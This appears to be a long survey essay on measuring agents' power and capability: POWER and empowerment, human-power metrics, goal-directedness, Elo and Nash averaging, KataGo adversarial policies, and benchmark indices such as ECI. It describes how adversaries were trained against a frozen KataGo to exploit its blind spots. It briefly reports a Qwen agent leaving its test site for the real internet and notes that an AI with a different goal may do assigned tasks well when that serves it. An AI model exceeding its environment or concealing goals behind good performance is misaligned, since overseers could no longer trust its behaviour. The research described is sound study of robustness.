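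R is a reward function drawn from some distribution of goals, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onward. In this total, each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for starting in s. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

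With rewards equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a free choice between two states is again worth 2/3. If the agent can visit the second state but must return at the next step, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 if γ is 1/2. This is lower than 2/3 because, when the second state has the better reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases at any horizon, since the agent can always end in either state.

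If the only goal in the distribution is to be in a certain dead end, that dead end has the most POWER. To address this dependence on the distribution, the paper takes any distribution and considers every way of rearranging which states get which rewards. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many rearrangements as it has less. This result doesn't require choosing a distribution, but it gives only a partial order, because often neither state's options include a copy of the other's. It also counts all rearrangements equally, though the paper acknowledges that some may be more likely than others.

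A position with more POWER isn't always the one that most agents would choose. In one example, one road leads to a place from which an agent can reach any of three outcomes, and another leads to a place from which it can reach only two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first place has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the second road is the best choice for two thirds of goals, because the first takes longer to reach the two outcomes available by both roads. This fits Tarsney's result that no complete ranking of positions reliably predicts which one an agent with unknown goals will choose.

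Like empowerment, POWER assumes that the agent makes the best use of its options. Anyone who can buy a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, so POWER treats winning as within their reach. An appendix to the paper drops this assumption and gives the example of an agent with an astronomically large number of actions. If the agent first goes left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and the other half to outcome 2. If it goes right, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5.

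If rewards are uniformly distributed, the right side is worth 3/4 to an ideal agent and the left side 2/3. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can reach only one outcome on the right, so the right side is worth 1/2 to it and the left side is better. The adjusted measure can also compare agents at the same starting point. An agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows everything except the two rare actions scores 3/4, and one that knows everything scores 5/6.

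This version measures skill and puts agents in a total order for a given starting point, discount factor and distribution of goals. But it averages rewards over goals, so changing the distribution can reverse the order, just as changing the weights on environments can reverse a ranking by universal intelligence.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Other researchers want to measure people's power so that an AI system can avoid reducing it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start with a list of goals the person might have. For each goal g they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried. Power in bits is then

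log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals on the list and ζ is a number that determines how much reliability counts. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. The measures come apart when results are uncertain. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses that have four different outcomes in all. Empowerment is 1 bit for both. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham prefer, the first person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power and the second has log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0.

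The probabilities also account for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is nine times as likely to pick the intended item as any particular other one. With eight items, the person picks the intended one with probability 9/16 and has 1.34 bits of power. With 100 items, the probability falls to 1/12 and power falls to −0.53 bits, while empowerment rises from 3 bits to 6.64. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu size gives eight items for this person.

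One test of the idea used a small simulated grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the grid and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. It was trained only to increase the human's power, with every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to get the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behavior in a simple case, but not that it ranks people's power correctly in more complicated ones.

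In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive the formula from a list of conditions. For example, adding a goal the person can't reach must not change their power, and their total power in two unrelated situations must be the sum of the bits from each. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which requires ζ > 1.

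The conditions don't fix the exact value of ζ, which can change the ranking. Suppose one person can attain two goals with certainty and another can attain any of six goals with probability 1/2. If ζ is 1.2, the second person has more power, by 1.39 bits to 1. If ζ is 2, the first has more, by 1 bit to 0.58. The list of goals also affects the ranking. Every goal on it counts equally, so replacing "drink tea" with "drink green tea" and "drink black tea" gives extra power to anyone who has both teas. Once the list, ζ and a model of human behavior are fixed, the measure gives a total order of people in their situations.

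Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that being able to attain many goals requires a certain amount of empowerment, but empowerment does not guarantee being able to attain many goals. For example, it may consist of influence over things that matter to no goal on the list.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether a person knows what their actions will do. Suppose that four labeled switches each light the lamp in a different room, and an electrician mixes up the wires so that every switch lights the wrong room. Choosing one switch can still produce four different results, so empowerment is still 2 bits, but a person who keeps trusting the labels will never light the intended room.

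Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the scores in simulated random environments that excluded both of these problems. The scores were correlated, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time. An AI system that maximizes a person's empowerment could therefore often choose a different state from one that maximizes the person's ability to attain goals.

### Empowerment as agents actually behave

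Replacing the maximum in empowerment's definition with an agent's actual policy turns it into a score for that agent. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* for AI agents that act by reading and writing text. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that an agent's action in a given state carries about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. They estimated it from records of the agents' runs, using a neural network that learned to treat different descriptions of the same situation as similar. In two simple games where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

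In these games, higher scores generally correlated with better performance. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

The results were mixed on more realistic tasks. Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of websites. On three of its four sites, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shop, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of how varied an agent's behavior was reached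 at most 0.16.

Some high scores came from influence that didn't help with the task. In 40% of its runs on the copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test site for the real internet, where it could reach many pages but couldn't complete its task. In a customer-service test with three sizes of Qwen, effective empowerment and reward ranked the models in the same order on airline tasks. The empowerment scores were 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, from the smallest model to the largest. On retail tasks, where all three failed almost every time, the order was reversed. The smaller models made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and the measure counted these as influence.

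The measure seems more useful for finding important moments within a run. In a version of the shop's administration site that required a login, typing a valid password scored an average of 0.154 bits and typing an invalid one scored −0.112, though nobody had specified that logging in was important. (The true quantity can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero, however successful it is, because an observer who knows the state learns nothing more from the action. Song and colleagues avoided this by giving the agents many different goals, which made them act differently in the same state. They left the goals out of the calculation, but the scores still depend on which goals they used to collect the runs.

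*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem with ranking policies this way. It defines an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its actions, and its empowerment as the information that flows from its actions to its observations. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker against each other and each sees only the other's moves, Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity.

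Abel and colleagues prove that, over any period, an agent's empowerment and plasticity can't add up to more than a maximum set by the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. An agent whose empowerment reaches this maximum therefore has no plasticity, meaning that nothing it observes affects what it does.

For example, suppose an environment shows the agent which of two buttons it has just pressed. An agent that presses buttons at random gets 1 bit per step, the highest possible score. An agent that always presses the left button gets 0, even if that is the only button it has reason to press. The empowerment of a single policy puts policies in a total order for a given environment, but a policy that acts at random can come first, so the order is not a ranking by optimization power.

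### How well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behavior. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes four steps to compute.

1. Choose a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function.
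2. For each average utility that an agent could get, find the most random policy that gets it. These policies represent pursuit of the goal at different levels of competence, without any further assumptions about behavior.
3. Find the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Calculate how much better it predicts the agent's actions than a uniformly random guess does, by comparing the average logarithms of the probabilities they give to those actions.

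Suppose a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best model also gives a probability of 0.8 to moving toward the cheese, and its advantage over a 50:50 guess is 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 1 bit. One that moves at random scores 0, and so does any mouse whose movements can't affect whether it gets the cheese.

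A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its behavior perfectly once we assume the mouse wants the worst outcome. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such an agent a negative score, but they leave the definition as it is. MEG therefore ranks policies by how strongly a goal explains them, not by how well they achieve it.

The difference also shows up in one of their experiments. An agent on a 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal while a wind sometimes pushed it toward a cliff. As the goal was enlarged from one square to four, MEG fell, even though the agent followed the optimal policy for each goal. If many ways of behaving would succeed, success is weak evidence that the agent was trying. Similarly, an outcome that is likely anyway counts for few bits of optimization.

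If the goal is unknown, MEG searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts behavior. In the same experiment, this version's score stayed high as the goal grew, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it preferred them. The score also depends on what the utility functions may refer to. If they may refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, because we can describe its goal as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful.

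MEG puts policies in a total order for a given goal and environment. Comparisons between tasks are less meaningful, because the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the options at each one. The order can also be fragile, since two policies that differ only in their first action may spend the rest of their time in different places and get very different scores.

The score of 0.28 bits doesn't explain why the mouse misses the cheese a fifth of the time. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not care much about cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by defining goal-directedness relative to a model's abilities. A model is less goal-directed if it has an ability that would help but doesn't use it. The paper tests models on four main tasks that require combining several abilities, and finds that most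 models are not fully goal-directed.

If models are ranked by how fully they use their abilities, a weak model that uses all of them can outrank a strong one that uses half, even if the strong one gets better results. This ranking helps predict whether more effort will improve a model's results, but it can't show which goal the model is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes weaker evidence of an AI system's goal as systems become more capable, because a system with a different goal may do its assigned tasks well when that serves its goal.

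## Ranking agents by who beats whom

When two agents want opposite outcomes, we can compare them by letting them compete and counting wins. This requires no baseline, list of goals or weights on environments. But it measures an agent's power only relative to its opponents, and the results don't always form a ranking.

### Ratings from wins and losses

The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a positive number called a strength. If two players have strengths s and t, the first wins with probability s/(s + t), so a player with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in three games out of four. The Elo system, which is common in chess and Go, puts the same model on a logarithmic scale. The chance that player i beats player j is

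1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, often 16 or 32, times the difference between the result and the prediction. With a constant of 32, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. Some capability indices for AI systems use the formula with a test as the opponent.

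Elo is an interval scale because its predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Equal increases in rating multiply a player's odds of winning by the same factor, but they need not correspond to equal increases in anything else, such as how well the player understands the game.

The model assumes that one number captures a player's strength against everyone, so odds multiply. If X beats Y with odds of 2 to 1 and Y beats Z with odds of 3 to 1, X must beat Z with odds of 6 to 1. If X's actual odds against Z are only 3 to 2, the order X, Y, Z is still right, but no ratings can reproduce all three results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are like this, transitive but not additive. If Z usually beats X, no ranking can place every player above the ones it usually beats.

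### Rock, paper and scissors

Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings imply that either program has an even chance of winning a match, even though the winner is certain.

Adding a second copy of the paper program makes the predictions worse. Scissors now beats two of its three opponents, while rock beats only one. If everyone plays everyone equally often, scissors ends up about 183 points above rock. The ratings then predict that scissors will beat rock 74% of the time, although it always loses. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) warns that copies of an opponent can inflate an agent's rating in this way.

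They also examine a real cycle among three Go programs. Two are versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network (which estimates who is winning) and the other its policy network (which suggests moves). The third is Zen.

| Result | Actual frequency | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
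| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favorite in two of the three matchups. The extended version gives the right one in all three because it also assigns each program a position (x, y) in a plane and adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the difference in ratings. This term can favor each program over the next in a cycle. However, the programs no longer have a single number that determines which is stronger.

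### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues split any table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. For the three players with the win rates below, their method first converts each win rate into the Elo lead that would produce it. Each player's rating is the average of their leads over all three players, counting a lead of 0 against themselves. This gives ratings of 50 for X, 0 for Y and −50 for Z. The cyclic part is whatever remains of each lead after subtracting the difference between the two players' ratings.

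| Matchup | First player wins | Elo lead | Explained by ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 85% | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| Y against Z | 85% | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| Z against X | 70% | 150 | −100 | 250 |

The ratings put Z last, although Z usually beats X. According to *The Network HHD* (2020), this split gives the perfectly transitive set of results closest to the real one, so no other ratings would fit these leads better. The large cyclic part shows how much any ranking of the three leaves out.

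Balduzzi and colleagues instead propose Nash averaging, which is designed to be unaffected by copies of agents. Two imaginary managers each choose a mix of agents, such as half X and half Y, and send a random member of the mix to play. A mix that no other mix can beat on average is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the method uses the most even one. Each agent's score is its average lead against that mix.

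For rock, paper and scissors, the mix is one third of each and everyone scores 0. (Each must beat its victim less than 100% of the time, say 99%, because a certain win corresponds to an infinite lead.) If a second paper is added, the two papers get one sixth each and everyone still scores 0. If one agent beats all the others, it makes up the whole mix, so the rest are scored only on their results against it.

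This can make the scores jump after a small change in one matchup. X, Y and Z all tie at 0, and they would still tie if Z beat X only 50.5% of the time. But if X beat Z 50.5% of the time, X would make up the whole mix, Z would score about −3, and Y would score −300, even though none of Y's results had changed.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. One manager chose a mix of agents, and the other chose the games that were hardest for that mix. The human baseline tied for first place with the best programs of the time. The researchers concluded that the usual averages had favored the programs because the collection contained too many games that suited them. Nash averaging sets the weights on environments automatically, but the weights depend on which agents and games are in the data. The researchers accept that a user may have good reason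 to disagree with those weights.

### Where cycles occur

Cycles would matter less if they occurred only among mediocre players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this is roughly true of the games people enjoy. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle because there are many ways to be average but few ways to lose to everyone or to play extremely well.

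Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles exist by letting players use their early moves as a code. Each player's moves identify its strategy, and a table then determines which of the two will lose on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle. A Go player can send about 1,000 bits before the result is settled, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody plays like this, and they place such strategies in the wide middle of their spinning-top model.

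For evidence about the rest of the shape, they studied nine real-world games, including Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most games, they generated about 1,000 agents using standard search programs with different settings, including some that tried to lose. They found the Nash mix, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated this with the remaining agents. The groups were largest at medium skill and shrank toward the top.

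Blotto, a game studied in game theory, was an exception. Players divide their forces among several battlefields, and the groups kept growing with skill because every predictable division loses to some other division. Rivals who divide money or troops among several fronts face a similar problem, so cycles may also persist among the most skilled competitors in some real conflicts.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

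In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network evaluated any position. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to most amateurs, and amateurs lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. If these were the only three players, Nash averaging would give them all the same score.

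"More powerful than" can therefore fail to be transitive even when one of the agents is far above human level. Beating one opponent is also weak evidence that an agent will beat another. The same adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

Leela Zero had the same weakness as KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat both programs without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

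KataGo's developers began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defenses of their own. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defense, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. Each defended system below faced an adversary that had trained against it.

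| System | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the attackers' win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 steps. But a new adversary could still beat every defense. In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the positions the attacks exploit rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, and that what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them. There are also so many variants that fixing one leaves others exploitable.

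The KataGo project has since released transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes a significant gain in strength. The 2024 results suggest that changing the architecture may not remove the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might.

### Does a large enough gap remove cycles?

In ordinary play, a very large gap in skill usually overwhelms any difference in style, so cycles usually need fairly even players. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put that advantage at about 17 points. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. If the best human needs that much help, an amateur who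 plays normally has essentially no chance.

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that games become mostly transitive at high skill. It refutes the simplest version of the spinning top, in which every strategy at one level beats every strategy at all lower levels. Czarnecki and colleagues also give a looser version, which compares whole groups of strategies and allows individual upsets. The adversary fits this version only because it lets one group contain players as different as KataGo and an amateur. Czarnecki and colleagues could easily have missed such an adversary in their experiments, because the search programs they generated had not been trained to beat a particular opponent.

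The reply is more convincing if we measure the gap from perfect play. A perfect Go player has no weakness to exploit. KataGo is far better than humans on average, but its average strength doesn't show how badly it plays in its worst positions. More search narrows that gap slowly. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 82% at a million search steps and 72% at 10 million.

The adversaries also had an advantage that many real opponents lack, since they could play any number of games against a system that wasn't learning from its defeats. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, and they suggest updating a system while an attacker is still looking for weaknesses. KataGo's losses are therefore most relevant to contests in which a weaker side can study a copy of the stronger one in advance.

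## Whether the abilities of AI systems fall on one axis

The cycle between KataGo, its adversary and amateur players shows that a single ranking of agents can fail, but not that it usually does. If every AI system that is better at mathematics were also better at programming, writing and planning, dominance alone would rank the systems, without any need to weight the abilities. Psychologists have looked for a similar pattern in people for more than a century, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI models.

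### The general factor in human testing

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every collection of mental tests. A single underlying variable, called the general factor, accounts for much of this correlation.

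In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is their level on the general factor times a number called the test's loading, plus a part specific to the test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose that vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary then correlates at 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with mental rotation, and arithmetic correlates at 0.56 with mental rotation. The factor accounts for a share of each test's variance equal to the square of its loading, which is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

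In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. If every test has a loading of 0.7 and scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation lower on the factor than another person will still outscore them on about a quarter of the tests. The general factor is therefore a useful predictor, but being higher on it doesn't guarantee a higher score on every test.

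A general factor also doesn't have to correspond to a single thing in the mind. Godfrey Thomson's *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916) showed that the same pattern of correlations could arise if each test drew on many small, unrelated abilities. Suppose there are 1,000 of these abilities and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A model with one factor and a loading of 0.71 for every test fits these correlations closely, even though the example includes no general ability.

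A factor analysis can also only detect differences between those tested. An ability that everyone has to the same degree, or that nobody has, does not affect the correlations.

### One score from many benchmarks

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one axis comes from the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who borrowed it from the theory behind modern intelligence tests. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

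score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. With a slope of 0.3, they should score 5%, 50%, 95% and nearly 100%. The formula is essentially the Elo formula with a benchmark as the opponent.

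A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the available scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

As with Elo ratings, only differences between scores matter, so someone has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates Gemini 3 Pro's score at 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

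The equation assumes that one number per model is enough. It would produce a ranking even if the models' abilities were unrelated to each other, although its predictions would then be poor. We therefore need separate evidence about how many dimensions these abilities have.

### How many factors there are

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance in performance, well above the usual figure for people. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests and found both a general factor and a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

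*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied a related method, principal component analysis, to the scores of about 100 public models. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first of these sums, called components, captured about 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

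By contrast, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and the basic modeling of language) described the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did. These findings are compatible because correlated factors can share an underlying general factor. Whether 80% counts as "one axis" depends on what the remaining 20% contains.

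In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that the largest pattern in benchmark scores after general capability separated models that were good at acting as agents from models that were good at vision and mathematics. He called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the agent end.

This second dimension can reverse the order of the best models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch AI calculated the index from mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scored a record 170. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Like agents A and B in the earlier table, neither model dominates the other, and the overall winner depends on how many benchmarks of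 each kind go into the index.

### What the axis depends on

A strong general factor can coexist with reversals like this one because the samples mix models of very different strength. Suppose two old models score 1 and 3 on mathematics and 3 and 1 on programming. Two new models score 11 and 13 on mathematics and 13 and 11 on programming. Within each generation, the model better at one subject is worse at the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, it is 0.92.

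A single axis would sort these models by generation almost perfectly but would be useless for choosing between two of the same age. The general factor therefore looks stronger or weaker depending on which models are in the sample. Public leaderboards also contain many slightly altered copies of the same few models, so 1,232 entries provide much less evidence than 1,232 independently built systems would.

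The axis also depends on which tests are used. If nine benchmarks out of ten are about programming, "general capability" will mostly mean programming. Existing benchmarks do have this kind of bias, because their designers favor tasks that a computer can grade, and developers train models heavily on the same kinds of task.

One could include more varied tests, but the overall ranking may then be less stable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, much as Arrow's theorem can be applied with environments as voters. They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and sensitive if trivial changes alter the overall ranking. In seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, they found that the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive.

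When models are compared by their average rank across tasks, adding other models can reverse the order of two of them. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks and loses on a third. Their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so X leads. If two more models come third and fourth on the first two tasks but finish between Y and X on the last one, X's average rank becomes 2 while Y's stays at 1.67. Y now leads, though neither model has changed. This can't happen if every task ranks the models in the same order, but in that case any one task would give the same ranking as the average.

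Despite this trade-off, some rankings from a diverse benchmark are still useful. A model that leads on all the tasks stays first whatever else changes, and one that leads on nearly all of them usually does too. But the benchmarks that best represent a wide range of abilities are also the least reliable for ranking two models with similar scores.

### Order without equal steps

Claims about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which each point represents the same amount of capability. The ECI equation appears to provide one only because it assumes a particular shape for the curve.

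Suppose four successive models have capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. If we replace each capability C with a "strength" of e^C, the benchmark's difficulty becomes 2.7 and the predicted score becomes strength/(strength + 2.7).

| Model | Capability | Strength | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Second | 1 | 2.7 | 50% |
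| Third | 2 | 7.4 | 73% |
| Fourth | 3 | 20.1 | 88% |

Both versions predict the same scores, so no benchmark result can show which is right, even though a new model every year would mean linear growth in capability and exponential growth in strength. The first version uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, shifted or stretched, which could be a reason to prefer it, but there is no strong reason to think that real benchmarks all share one curve. If each benchmark can have its own curve, any relabeling of the capabilities that keeps their order will fit equally well, so the scores can establish that order but not the size of the steps between capabilities.

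IQ scores have the same limitation. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because psychologists fit people's ranks to a bell curve whose width they chose.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress, judging each curve by how well it predicts later results. Three of the four measures accelerated: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best fit for these three measures was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

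The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on this kind of setup. Epoch AI also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, and that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming.

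The fourth measure is weak evidence against a single axis. One curve may bend and another may not only because their scales have steps of different sizes. A reversal of order is better evidence, because stretching the scales cannot remove it. If both benchmarks accurately measured the same underlying quantity, Astra could not lead in mathematics while Fable leads in software engineering.

### Profiles of ability

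Some researchers give each AI system several ability scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model rates every question in a benchmark on each scale. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

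They did this for 15 language models and 63 tasks. Since the scales describe individual questions, they can show that a benchmark meant to test reasoning mostly tests knowledge. They also predict whether a given system will succeed on a new question. A single index can make that prediction only by assuming that a question that is hard for one system is hard for all the others.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes its dimensions from psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. A factor analysis of those two models would have missed this weakness because both had it.

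Each of the ten areas counts for 10% of the total, so the total is another weighted average. A system could reach 90% without being able to remember anything from one day to the next, and only the profile of ten separate scores would show that gap. But ten scores often give no overall ranking of two systems, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants to know whether a system has passed some limit.

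### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

This became a practical question in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in effect proposed that a single number not derived from benchmarks should help determine how fast companies develop AI.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 here, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the loss after the model has learned to predict a huge body of text and before developers train it further. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model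 for good answers and successful actions.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a text takes fewer bits to store when the predictor assigns it a higher probability. If Pachocki is right, prediction loss measures the common source of a model's abilities, while benchmarks measure some of the results.

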